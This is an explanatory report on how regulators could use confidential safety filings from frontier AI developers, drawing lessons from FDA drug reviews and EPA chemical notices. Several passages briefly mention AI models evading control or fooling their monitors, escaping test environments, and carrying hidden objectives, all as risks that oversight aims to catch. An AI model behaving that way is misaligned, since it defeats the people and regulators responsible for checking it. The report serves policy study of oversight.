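# Can regulators make use of confidential safety filings from frontier AI developers?

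## What a confidential safety filing is and what using one requires

A confidential safety filing is a document about risks, tests or incidents that a company gives to a public body and that the public cannot see. Regulators of medicines, chemicals and banks have long used such documents. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, now send them too. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that call for them, while the US federal government and the British government rely on voluntary cooperation. The filings cover risks such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or acting outside its developer's control. To use them, a government needs regulatory capacity, meaning the staff, expertise and legal powers to act on what it receives.

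The idea is only a few years old in AI. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed registration and reporting requirements as a building block of regulation, so that officials could see what companies were developing. President Biden imposed testing and reporting duties by executive order in October 2023, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters. Companies' own promises to share information have been loosely worded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks for information sharing because the company had written only that it "may" or would "aim to" pass material to governments.

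### What developers know and governments do not

A training run is the computation that produces a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Engineers measure the size of a run by counting its arithmetic operations. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations (a hundred trillion trillion), including any later fine-tuning. The company knows this figure, which outsiders can only estimate. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a regulator may need the figure to establish jurisdiction over a company, but may have no power to demand it until it has established jurisdiction.

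Developers also know how their models behave under attack. They learn this through red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave dangerously to find its weaknesses. Companies publish some of the results when they release a model, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that the published accounts often omit the method and sometimes do not name the outside testers. Someone who reads only the published version cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result.

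A developer's catastrophic risk assessment, based partly on such tests, is its own estimate of whether a model could contribute to mass casualties, very large damage or loss of control. California's legislators set the threshold at a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

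Outsiders have the least information when an assessment concerns a model that only the company's own staff use. Such a model generates none of the user complaints, press coverage or academic papers that a public product does, and it may be riskier. Kwon and Casper note that companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, for research, and that internal systems can have permission to change code or launch new training runs. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists what a company could tell a regulator about these models, including the share of computing power they use, how long they run without a human steering them, what proportion of their changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to make a model fool the systems that monitor it.

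A company's logs may also record incidents that the public might never hear about, such as a model breaking out of a test environment or a thief copying a model's weights. California, New York and Illinois call the events that a developer must report to the state "critical safety incidents".

Other industries give some reason to worry about leaving all this knowledge with the companies. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) note in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that ExxonMobil researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative, so policymakers lacked evidence that the company already had. AI developers publish more about the dangers of their products than oil companies did, but they too choose what to publish.

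### Summary, report, data or access

A regulator may get any of four things. A summary gives the company's conclusions. A full report adds the methods, results and reasoning. The underlying data are the raw records, such as transcripts of each test and graders' scores. Access to the model lets the regulator's own testers query it and sometimes examine its internal computations.

In an invented example, a company hires testers to try to get a new model to plan an intrusion into a water plant's control software. They make 1,000 attempts, and the company's graders judge that 30 produced a usable plan. The company adds a filter and tests again.

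In a summary, a company might write that its safeguards held in 97 percent of attempts, that it has since fixed the main weakness, and that the remaining risk is low. Even if all of this is true, the regulator learns only that testing took place and how the company interpreted the results. It doesn't get the information an official would need to dispute that interpretation.

The full report shows that 27 of the 30 successes came from a single technique, which splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. The testers tried that technique only 60 times, so it worked 45 percent of the time. An attacker who knows the technique will use it rather than the others, so the 97 percent figure is a poor measure of the danger. The report also gives the result of the second test, in which the technique worked in 3 of 60 attempts with the filter in place. It does not explain how the graders decided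 that a plan was usable or exactly what the second test consisted of.

A specialist in industrial control systems reads the transcripts and finds another 40 replies that the graders had marked as harmless but that an experienced intruder could have used. She also sees that the second test reused the wording of the first, so the filter may have learned to recognise those 60 prompts and little else. The transcripts cannot show whether this happened, because nobody tried new wording.

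Access to the model can settle whether a filing's safety claim holds. For example, a regulator's testers might rephrase the company's test requests and get the model to comply in 20 of 50 attempts. They might also ask for the version the company's engineers use and find that it has no filter. But these tests only show how the model behaves now. The testers would still need the company's documents to learn what it knew earlier, who approved the release, and what the graders were told to count.

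*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments on how much access helps an auditor. The researchers trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how deeply each could look into a model, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. In one task, the auditor had to decide whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different one. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive. In another task, measuring whether a model treated two groups differently, more queries and computing power helped more than deeper access did. Both tasks used small models built for the experiments, so the results may not carry over to frontier models. Still, a regulator with only transcripts would struggle to notice a substituted response. The paper also cites an earlier exercise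 in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered a hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

### The five steps of use

To use a filing, a public body has to receive it, understand it, check it, decide what to do about it and enforce that decision. Each step requires different capabilities, so an office that can do one may be unable to do the next.

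Receiving a filing depends mostly on law. Companies need a legal duty to file, and the office needs to know which companies the duty covers and which events they must report. Defining those events can take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, the United States still had no settled definition of a reportable incident. The office also needs secure storage for the filings. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) outlines a scheme for auditors inside companies, drawing on the US Federal Reserve's rules for confidential bank information. Generalists would read policies on ordinary office systems, while technical evaluators would see red-teaming logs and model weights only in rooms without an outside network connection. A government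 office that holds the same material would need similar controls.

Understanding a filing takes expertise, and enough staff that the experts have time to read it. In the water plant example, the reader must see that the 60 attempts matter more than the other 940. This is harder because, according to the Institute for Security and Technology, there are no agreed methods for evaluating loss of control, or even a model's abilities in cyberattack and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Two companies that both report a "low" risk may therefore mean different things by it, and a competent official may be unable to say which is safer.

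Checking requires all three parts of regulatory capacity: an information request power, which is legal authority to demand more documents, data or access than the company has volunteered; people who can run tests; and computers to run them on. Government testers have already found weaknesses this way. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American AI institutes non-public versions of their safeguards, and that the testers found ways around them, which the companies then used to strengthen the safeguards. An information request power is less useful on its own than it seems because, as Kwon and Casper point out, officials must already know what to request and from whom.

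An accurate check can also mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe audits that examine the best-behaved of a company's many models, or that examine the right model before an engineer changes a filter or connects a new tool. They define four levels of assurance, the highest of which would let an auditor rule out significant deception by the company. They say the top two levels are not yet feasible because both the necessary technology and organisations are lacking. So for now, even a well-funded regulator would have to trust some of what a company tells it.

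To decide, an office needs a standard that states what level of risk is too high, and an official with the authority to apply it. The burden of proof also matters a great deal. If the company must show that a product is safe before selling it, a thin or confusing filing counts against the company, and the regulator can wait for a better one. But when the regulator must show that the product is dangerous, the company benefits from both a poor filing and any delay in reading it.

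Enforcement also requires legal authority, as well as lawyers and a budget for going to court. The law could allow a regulator to fine a developer for failing to file, order it to fix a safeguard, or ban a model's release. A regulator that can only impose fines for late or missing filings cannot block a model, even if the filing convinces officials that it should not be released.

### Why filings are secret and what secrecy costs

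Companies and legislators give several reasons for keeping filings from the public, including the protection of trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy, or alert a rival to a new training run well before the product appears. They add that a rival who saw a large shift towards internal research might speed up its own. Another reason is security, because a description of how a safeguard works also shows human attackers, or a model trying to avoid oversight, how to get round it. Some filings contain dangerous technical detail, such as the 30 transcripts from the water plant test, each of which is a plan for an intrusion. California's legislators exempted these documents from the state's public records law on safety grounds, finding that disclosure could threaten the public or compromise the response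 to an incident.

The remaining reason for confidentiality is that employees may write more frankly about a near miss if they do not expect their words to appear in a newspaper or in court. This is plausible but hard to confirm, since outsiders cannot compare a confidential filing with what the company would have written for the public. Confidentiality also secures only part of the candour that a regulator wants, because a company that fears its regulator still has reason to write carefully. Charnock and colleagues concede that a private channel spares a company public embarrassment but leaves the risk that the regulator will object to what it reads.

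None of these reasons applies to a whole document. A company could publish the number of attempts and successes in the water plant test without publishing any of the plans. Charnock and colleagues suggest this kind of split, giving the public a general account and the regulator the sensitive parts.

When a safety filing is confidential, nobody outside the regulator can catch what its staff miss. If the company had published its full report, a graduate student might have spotted the 27 successes in 60 attempts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes this complaint about a classified federal process for assessing the cyberattack abilities of new models. In that process, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and no outside expert is in a position to correct a mistake. Secrecy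 also hides the regulator's conduct, so outsiders can't tell whether experts have studied a filing for a month or nobody has opened it.

People who work on these laws disagree about how much a filing is worth under such conditions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem that AI changes quickly, so legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early or be too late if they wait. Filings give them evidence they would otherwise lack, and even an unread filing records a company's claims, which investigators can later compare with what happened. Others worry about false assurance. Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in the California or New York laws for verifying the summaries that companies send, so officials are left to accept them at face value, and people who know that an office receives safety filings may assume it has confirmed them. A third view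 is that filings work when a government combines them with testing or publication, and do little otherwise. Bommasani and colleagues lean this way when they argue from the history of tobacco that transparency without independent verification is not enough. Singer and colleagues also want verification, so much of the disagreement is over whether to require filings before anyone can check them.

### Who files what today

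The New York entry follows Kwon and Casper's account of the law as of January 2026. The US federal entry draws on the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists.

| Jurisdiction | Who files | What | With whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | No mandatory filing; developers may take part voluntarily | Access to models before release | Center for AI Standards and Innovation and national security agencies |
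| United Kingdom | No mandatory filing; developers may take part voluntarily | Access to models and safeguards for testing | AI Security Institute |
| European Union | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Safety frameworks, model reports and serious incident reports | European AI Office |
| California | Frontier developers; summaries only from those with revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incident reports; summaries of risk assessments for internal use, normally quarterly | Office of Emergency Services |
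| New York | Large frontier developers | Registration, quarterly summaries of risk assessments for internal use, critical safety incident reports | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois | Frontier developers | Critical safety incident reports, under a framework similar to California's | State authorities |

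## Drug applications at the US Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has reviewed confidential applications from drug companies since 1938. A company may not sell a new medicine in the United States until the agency approves it. The company must show that the drug is safe and, since 1962, that it works.

### From application to decision

A new drug application contains the company's analyses of all its animal and human trials. According to *Publication of Clinical Trials Supporting Successful New Drug Applications* (2008), it also describes the drug's ingredients, how the drug acts in the body, and how the company makes and packages it. The company also submits the raw trial data for each patient, so the agency doesn't have to rely on the company's averages.

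If an application is too incomplete to review, officials can send it back with a "refuse-to-file" letter. FDA staff studied 103 of these letters and counted 644 reasons for refusal, about 85 percent of them scientific (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021, *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters*). This power protects reviewers' time, because the company has to fix its filing before anyone spends months on it.

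Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and chemists then read the parts that concern them. Their most important check depends on the protocol, a plan the company files before the results exist that fixes what a trial will measure and how the company will analyse the data. A company must register every trial it intends to use in an application and submit a protocol for it (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008, *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*). The company must later report its results using the methods in the protocol, and FDA statisticians run their own analyses of the raw data.

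Suppose a company tests a useless drug on 20 unrelated symptoms, each with a 5 percent chance of seeming to improve by luck. The probability that at least one will seem to improve is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, so a company that could choose its main result afterwards would probably have a success to report. If the protocol names one symptom in advance as the primary outcome, the chance of a false success falls to 5 percent.

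The reviewers judge whether the trials meet the legal standard of "substantial evidence of effectiveness" and whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. If they decide against approval, the agency sends a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and often suggests how to fix them. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (2014) sorts these deficiencies into efficacy, safety, manufacturing and labelling.

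Enforcement takes little effort at this stage because the company cannot legally sell the drug until the agency approves it. Officials don't have to prove that the drug is dangerous or win a court case. But the agency still depends on companies to submit everything they have, and its statisticians can correct a misleading analysis much more easily than they can notice a missing trial.

### Antidepressants in the files and in the journals

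Turner and colleagues used the agency's reviews to find out how much trial evidence was missing from medical journals. They examined 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, of 12 antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 1987 and 2004. They got the reviews for the eight older drugs from colleagues who had made freedom of information requests, and the other four sets from the agency's website. They then looked for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none.

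| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive, against the FDA's view | No article found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA considered 51 percent of the trials positive. In the journals, 94 percent of the published trials (48 of 51) looked positive. The 11 articles that contradicted the agency all covered trials in which the drug had failed on the protocol's primary outcome. Each article presented a more favourable result as the main finding, and nine left out the failed outcome.

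The researchers also compared effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between the average results on the drug and on a placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much patients' results vary. The effect size was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's files and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. Each of the 12 drugs had a larger effect size in the journals, by 11 to 69 percent.

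The study shows that the FDA could reach its own conclusion about the drugs. Its staff had the protocols and the raw data, so a company could not persuade them by changing what a trial was meant to test after seeing the results. The study does not show that the agency was wrong to approve the drugs, since the full data still favoured them over placebo on average. Doctors had neither the protocols nor the raw data, and many were choosing treatments from an inflated published record while the FDA held a more accurate one. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies to journals or journals had rejected them.

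The gap has since narrowed. In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 trials that were not positive, compared with about a tenth for the older drugs. Published effect sizes were inflated by 0.05, down from 0.10. Between the two groups of drugs, journals and legislators had introduced rules on registering trials and reporting their results. Those rules may explain the improvement, although four drugs of one type are a small sample.

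### Rejection letters and press releases

The FDA usually publishes its reviews of the drugs it approves. For most of its history, it kept its rejection letters confidential, so patients and investors relied on what companies chose to announce. Peter Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the agency and could read the letters, measured how the announcements differed from them in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015).

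One study examined all 61 applications that first received a complete response letter from the FDA's drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. It divided each letter, and any press release that followed, into separate statements and checked which ones matched. The letters contained 687 statements about deficiencies, and the press releases covered 93 of them, or 14 percent. In 11 cases the company issued no press release, and in another 13 the release matched nothing in the letter. Thirty-two letters called for a new trial of safety or efficacy, and companies mentioned this in press releases in 19 of those cases. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one of the companies announced this.

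Karst and Torrente (2015), two lawyers who advise drug companies, objected in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* that the study did not show how many of the 687 statements mattered to investors, and that FDA employees who wanted to publish the letters were hardly neutral judges. They have a point about the 14 percent, since a letter can list many small deficiencies that no press release would mention. Their objection is a much weaker explanation for why companies left out deaths or the need for another trial. Chahal and colleagues later found that companies disclosed even less about refuse-to-file letters, announcing 16 percent of the letters and 5 percent of the reasons.

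In 2010 the FDA considered publishing its rejection letters but did not act. In July 2025 it put more than 200 letters from 2020 to 2024 in a public database. *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort* (Eglovitch, 2025) reported that all of them concerned drugs the agency had later approved, and that most were already in the public approval files. That September the FDA released 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them, with company names left in and trade secrets removed.

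The policy has been unstable since then. Dickos and Butler (2026) noted in *CRL Release Update* that the agency had reversed its long-standing position without the usual public notice or request for comments. In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the agency for advance warning of each release and a chance to propose redactions. The company also argued that poorly redacted letters could mislead readers about the agency's conclusions, according to Debevoise's *FDA's Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters ("CRLs")* (2026). The FDA stopped publishing letters that month. A government spokesperson confirmed the pause in July, and days later the agency posted 14 more letters, Fierce Biotech reported. In October the agency restated, in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), that it was committed to releasing letters. By mid-November it appeared to have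 paused again, according to Liu (2026) in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

A regulator that plans to let outsiders catch its mistakes also needs staff to prepare the documents for publication. Scott Gottlieb, who led the agency from 2017 to 2019, favoured releasing the letters but decided against it. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response* (2026) quotes a statement in which he blamed the work of redacting them and said industry objections had never been the problem.

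### Fees, deadlines and staff

Drug companies pay for much of their own regulation. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, a company pays the FDA when it applies for approval, and the agency uses the money to hire reviewers. The fee for an application with clinical data now exceeds $4 million, and in recent years fees have paid for about two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. In return, the agency accepts targets for how quickly it will decide. The original target for most applications was 12 months, Psychiatric Times notes. Congress later shortened it to ten, with a six-month target for drugs that treat serious illnesses for which there is no good alternative treatment. Congress must renew the arrangement periodically, and the current version expires at the end of September 2027.

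Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* (2008). That is a large benefit for patients waiting for a useful drug. Critics worried that reviewers would rush and that the agency would become dependent on the companies it regulates. Funding AI oversight through fees would carry the same risk of dependence.

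Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues tested the second worry in a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), they collected approval times for every drug with a new active ingredient that the FDA had reviewed between 1950 and 2004, and looked for changes after the deadlines were introduced. Approvals had begun to cluster in the two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those two months were up to five times as likely as others to leave the market later or need a serious safety warning, according to a summary in *News Briefs*.

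Pressure on reviewers is one explanation. Another is that difficult applications take longer, so the riskiest drugs end up close to the deadline. But in that case we would expect the drugs that missed their deadlines to have the most problems, and they had fewer than those approved just in time. Companies withdraw few drugs, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The FDA rejected the finding, and Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* (2008) reported that officials were preparing a rebuttal. A further analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012 again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. The evidence is observational, but it gives some reason to think that regulators review filings less well under time pressure.

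The agency now has fewer people to meet its targets. In March 2025 its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, announced a plan to cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. Officials said the cuts would spare drug reviewers, but many employees also took early retirement. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that in November 2026 the agency had more than 1,000 open positions and was rebuilding its drug and biologics divisions, and that companies were finding it harder to deal with the agency. The FDA also has no permanent head. Gardner (2026) reported in *White House pulls nomination for FDA nominee Overton* that Commissioner Marty Makary left in May 2026 and that in November the White House withdrew its nominee to replace him.

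Makary had meanwhile started a voucher programme in June 2025 that aimed to decide on selected drugs in one to two months, with a council of political appointees overseeing the reviews. *FDA Shelves Fast-Track Drug Review Initiative* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that the agency issued 22 vouchers and approved about a dozen of the drugs, some of them eight months or more ahead of the normal schedule. Lurie, by then a former FDA official, complained that the programme gave review decisions to political appointees and risked consumers' safety. Kuntz reports that the agency has stopped issuing vouchers and that career scientists are back in charge of the timetable, although a government spokesperson says the programme continues. A change of leadership can evidently alter how carefully an agency reads its filings without any change in the law.

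### Vioxx and the limits of power after approval

Vioxx, a Merck painkiller that went on sale in 1999, was one of the drugs the FDA approved close to a deadline. In 2000 Merck gave the agency the results of a trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Patients on Vioxx had four or five times as many heart attacks as those on naproxen. Merck argued that naproxen had protected the other patients' hearts. VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

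The agency's outside advisers discussed the results in February 2001, and officials spent more than a year negotiating with Merck over the drug's label. The new label, with the heart attack figures, appeared in April 2002. Merck kept selling the drug until September 2004, when a trial against a placebo found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

The FDA had received the warning, and its staff understood it, more than four years before the drug left the market, but the agency lacked the authority to take a moderate step. Before approval, doubt about a drug's safety would have kept it off the market. Afterwards, officials could ask Merck to run a new trial or strengthen the label, but they generally could not order either. Sandra Kweder, a senior official in the agency's drug centre, told a Senate committee in 2005 that the agency had to negotiate the wording of labels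 with companies. The FDA could start proceedings to withdraw its approval, but to do so it needed evidence that the drug was unsafe, and the best evidence would have come from a trial it had no power to demand.

In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA had no clear and effective process for deciding what to do about safety problems in drugs already on sale, and that unclear roles within the agency made this worse. It also suggested that Congress consider giving the agency more power to require studies after approval. But more authority alone would not have been enough, because officials also needed to know who was responsible for using it.

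Congress responded with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007. The FDA can now order a company to study a safety problem after approval, require changes to a label, restrict how doctors and pharmacies supply a risky drug, and fine companies that do not comply. The law also required companies to publish basic trial results, which gave outsiders some of the information once available only in the agency's files.

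### What an AI regulator could copy

Legislators could give an AI regulator most of the FDA's legal powers, including the power to return an inadequate filing, demand the raw records behind a summary, and keep a model off the market until the company has made its case. Vioxx is a reason to add powers that apply after release, such as ordering new tests, because a developer may learn about a danger only once people are using the model.

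The FDA's scientific methods are harder to transfer. A drug reviewer can check whether patients on the drug did better than patients on a placebo, using an agreed measure and statistical test. AI safety testing has no settled equivalent. In the invented water plant test, officials have no accepted rule for whether to judge the model by all the attempts or only by those that used the best technique, or for how low the success rate must be. The result also depends on how skilled and persistent the testers are. Officials cannot expect to count victims as they could with Vioxx, because the harms that most concern them are rare or have not happened yet. Developers also keep altering their models, whereas a drug's chemical composition stays the same after approval.

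An AI regulator could still borrow the protocol. A developer could file its test plan before running the tests, stating which attacks it would try, how many times, what graders would count as a success, and what result would stop the release. Experts might disagree about whether the plan was good, but officials could at least see whether the company had changed it after seeing the results.

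## Chemical notices at the US Environmental Protection Agency

A company that wants to make a new industrial chemical in the United States must first notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers the chemicals in products such as paints, plastics and cleansers, originally let the company go ahead unless the agency intervened, whereas a drug company had to wait for approval. In 2016 Congress changed the law so that companies could no longer go ahead just because the agency had not intervened. EPA's record before and after the change helps to show how much a regulator with few staff gains from stronger powers.

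### Approval by default

A company must send EPA a premanufacture notice at least 90 days before it starts producing a new chemical. The notice gives the chemical's identity, the manufacturing process, the expected volume and uses, and any test results the company has. Under the original law, the company could begin production after the 90 days unless officials had found a reason to act. An AI law has the same default if it lets a developer release a model while officials are still reading the developer's filing.

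The law did not require companies to test a new chemical before submitting a notice. Tests can take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a company that did no testing had no bad results to report. *Chemical Regulation* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, reported EPA's estimate that only about 15 percent of notices included health or safety test data. For the rest, reviewers used computer models that compared the new chemical with similar ones that had already been tested. A 2001 study of polymers found that these models predicted toxicity to rainbow trout very accurately but were wrong about the effects on algae in about a quarter of cases. EPA officials thought the models were more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger, but the agency had not validated their overall accuracy for regulatory use.

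The reviews led to action on more than 3,500 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted by 2005. In over 1,600 of these cases, the company withdrew its notice, sometimes after officials said they planned to impose controls. Where EPA took no action, reviewers may have considered the chemical safe or known too little to object. Companies could later increase production or find new uses without telling EPA, unless it had written a rule for that chemical.

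EPA had even less control over the 62,000 chemicals already on the market when its reviews began in 1979. To order tests, officials had to show that existing data were insufficient, that tests were necessary, and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or was produced in large quantities with substantial exposure. So they needed evidence about toxicity or exposure before they could make a company collect more. A rule requiring tests took two to ten years to finish, and EPA had issued such rules for only 185 chemicals.

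Banning a chemical was even harder. EPA spent ten years on asbestos, reviewed more than 100 studies and concluded that it could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 the agency banned almost all products that contained it. Manufacturers sued, and in 1991 a federal appeals court overturned much of the ban because EPA had not shown, as the law required, that a ban was the least burdensome way to protect the public.

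### Secrecy claims and the cost of lifting them

EPA officials told GAO that about 95 percent of premanufacture notices contained information the company claimed as confidential. The agency could reject a claim, but it challenged only about 14 a year because each challenge took a lot of work. Companies withdrew nearly all the claims the agency challenged. Officials had chosen claims that looked doubtful, so the others may have been stronger on average, but companies evidently had little reason to limit what they claimed.

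Because the filings were confidential, EPA also generally could not share them with state agencies or foreign governments. However, Illinois officials saw some of them in a study that chemical companies agreed to support. The officials used the toxicity data to plan for chemical emergencies and found companies that had apparently reported information to EPA but failed to give it to the state as required.

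A government that later discloses confidential filings may have to compensate the companies that submitted them. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court considered data that Monsanto had sent EPA to get permission to sell pesticides. Monsanto objected to provisions that let EPA publish the company's health and safety data and use the data to evaluate rivals' products. The Court held that the data were Monsanto's property to the extent that they were trade secrets under state law. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use.

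The justices decided whether disclosure would be a taking based on the law in force when Monsanto filed the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the pesticide law guaranteed that EPA would keep trade secrets confidential, so the agency would owe compensation if it broke that guarantee. Before that period, the law contained no such guarantee. Afterward, it specified which data EPA could disclose, and Monsanto filed anyway because it wanted to sell its products. The government would owe nothing for disclosing data filed in the earlier or later period, as long as it followed the law. The Court did not forbid disclosure of data from any period.

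Legislators can therefore provide for publication at little cost if they do so before companies file. If California published AI filings that it had promised to keep secret, developers could claim compensation for any trade secrets in them, such as details of a training method. A count of failed safety tests would be harder to present as a trade secret. But advance notice may not always be enough. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to file ingredient lists and allowed the state to publish them.

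### What DuPont did not file

Section 8(e) of the chemicals law requires a company to tell EPA immediately if it obtains information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. Agency guidance allows 30 days. As with the duty to report critical safety incidents in the AI laws, the company is the first to judge whether it has anything to report.

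From 1951 DuPont used a chemical called PFOA in connection with its Teflon products at a plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia. In *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (2005), Granta Nakayama, then EPA's head of enforcement, set out what the agency believed the company had known. In 1981 DuPont studied pregnant workers and their babies and found that PFOA had crossed the placenta. EPA had known of this only from animal studies. In 1987 the company learned that drinking water in homes near the plant exceeded its own safety guideline for PFOA, and tests in 1988 and 1991 confirmed this. According to EPA, DuPont reported neither finding. In 1997 the agency used its powers under the plant's hazardous waste permit to ask for all "known toxicological information" about PFOA, and DuPont's reply left out the 1981 study.

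EPA learned of the study from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained DuPont's documents through a lawsuit over contaminated water. He sent copies to the agency in March 2001, almost 20 years after the company had the results. EPA had used its power to request information, but its staff had no way of telling that the answer was incomplete.

Nakayama calculated that the maximum fine for withholding the 1981 study was $183.8 million, based on 7,204 days at $25,000 a day, rising to $27,500 in 1997. But a judge might have decided that the omission had not directly disrupted the agency's work, which would have cut the fine to about $6.1 million under EPA's penalty policy. Or the judge might have counted only the five years before the agency filed its complaint, for a maximum of $16.6 million. The case over the water tests was weaker, and EPA was partly to blame. In the 1990s it had let companies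 settle past failures to report, under terms so unclear that the judge said she was "having great difficulty making sense" of them.

In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay $10.25 million and spend another $6.25 million on research and school science projects. The company did not admit liability, according to ENR's *DuPont to Pay $10 Million Penalty in Settlement with EPA*. The fine was the largest administrative penalty EPA had obtained, although it was less than 6 percent of the theoretical maximum for the 1981 study alone. It may still have deterred other companies, because Nakayama reported that companies had sent EPA significantly more risk information since the agency filed its first complaint in 2004.

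### Risk notices in a backlog

DuPont replaced PFOA with a related chemical called GenX, and this time it filed risk notices with EPA. It sent 16 between 2006 and 2013, according to The Intercept's *EPA Withheld Reports of Substantial Risk Posed by 1,240 Chemicals* (2021). They included animal studies that had found cancer and reproductive problems. EPA published its final toxicity assessment of GenX in October 2021, drawing largely on DuPont's studies. By then GenX had reached the drinking water of more than a million people in North Carolina.

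EPA had meanwhile nearly stopped posting risk notices on its public database. It posted 569 in 2018 but only one between January 2019 and November 2021. EPA (2022) explained that a single employee had done most of the work by hand and retired in December 2018, and that colleagues who might have taken over were busy with other work. Members of the public could still request copies, but they had to know what to ask for.

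Two EPA scientists told The Intercept that the notices were also hard to find inside the agency, because they were only in an internal database that was difficult to search. One said that the notices went into a "black hole" and that nobody evaluated them. EPA denied this and said that its staff promptly reviewed each one. EPA resumed posting notices in January 2022, less than a month after an advocacy group sued for records about them (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Resumes Posting Chemical Risk Data to Agency Website*, 2022). By that November, the agency had published more than 3,300 notices from the three missing years, according to an EPA announcement (2022).

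A later announcement gives the scientists' account some support. EPA (2025) said in October that a team had cleared a backlog of more than 3,000 risk notices awaiting review. The team marked 920 of them as high interest and sent them to staff across the agency. EPA credited the Trump administration and said that the backlog had grown over the previous four years, so officials had a political reason to make it sound bad. Even so, a backlog of that size makes it unlikely that EPA reviewed every notice promptly.

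As part of its remedy, EPA adopted a better system for sorting new notices and an automated weekly email to staff whose work the notices might affect. Neither change needed a new law, and the agency could presumably have made both years earlier. Sorting a notice takes much less work than assessing the risk it describes, so clearing the backlog did not mean that toxicologists had studied all 3,000 notices.

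### Stronger powers after 2016

Congress changed the chemicals law in 2016, with large majorities of both parties voting in favor. The reform dealt with most of the weaknesses GAO had described.

| | Original law | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| EPA makes no decision on a new chemical | The company may start production after the review period | The company must wait |
| EPA wants tests | It must write a rule | It can issue an order |
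| EPA wants to restrict a chemical already on sale | It must choose the least burdensome measure that gives adequate protection | It judges the risk without considering cost, and need not prove that its measure is the least burdensome |
| A company wants secrecy | It makes a claim, which EPA rarely challenges | It must justify most claims when it files, and renew them after ten years |

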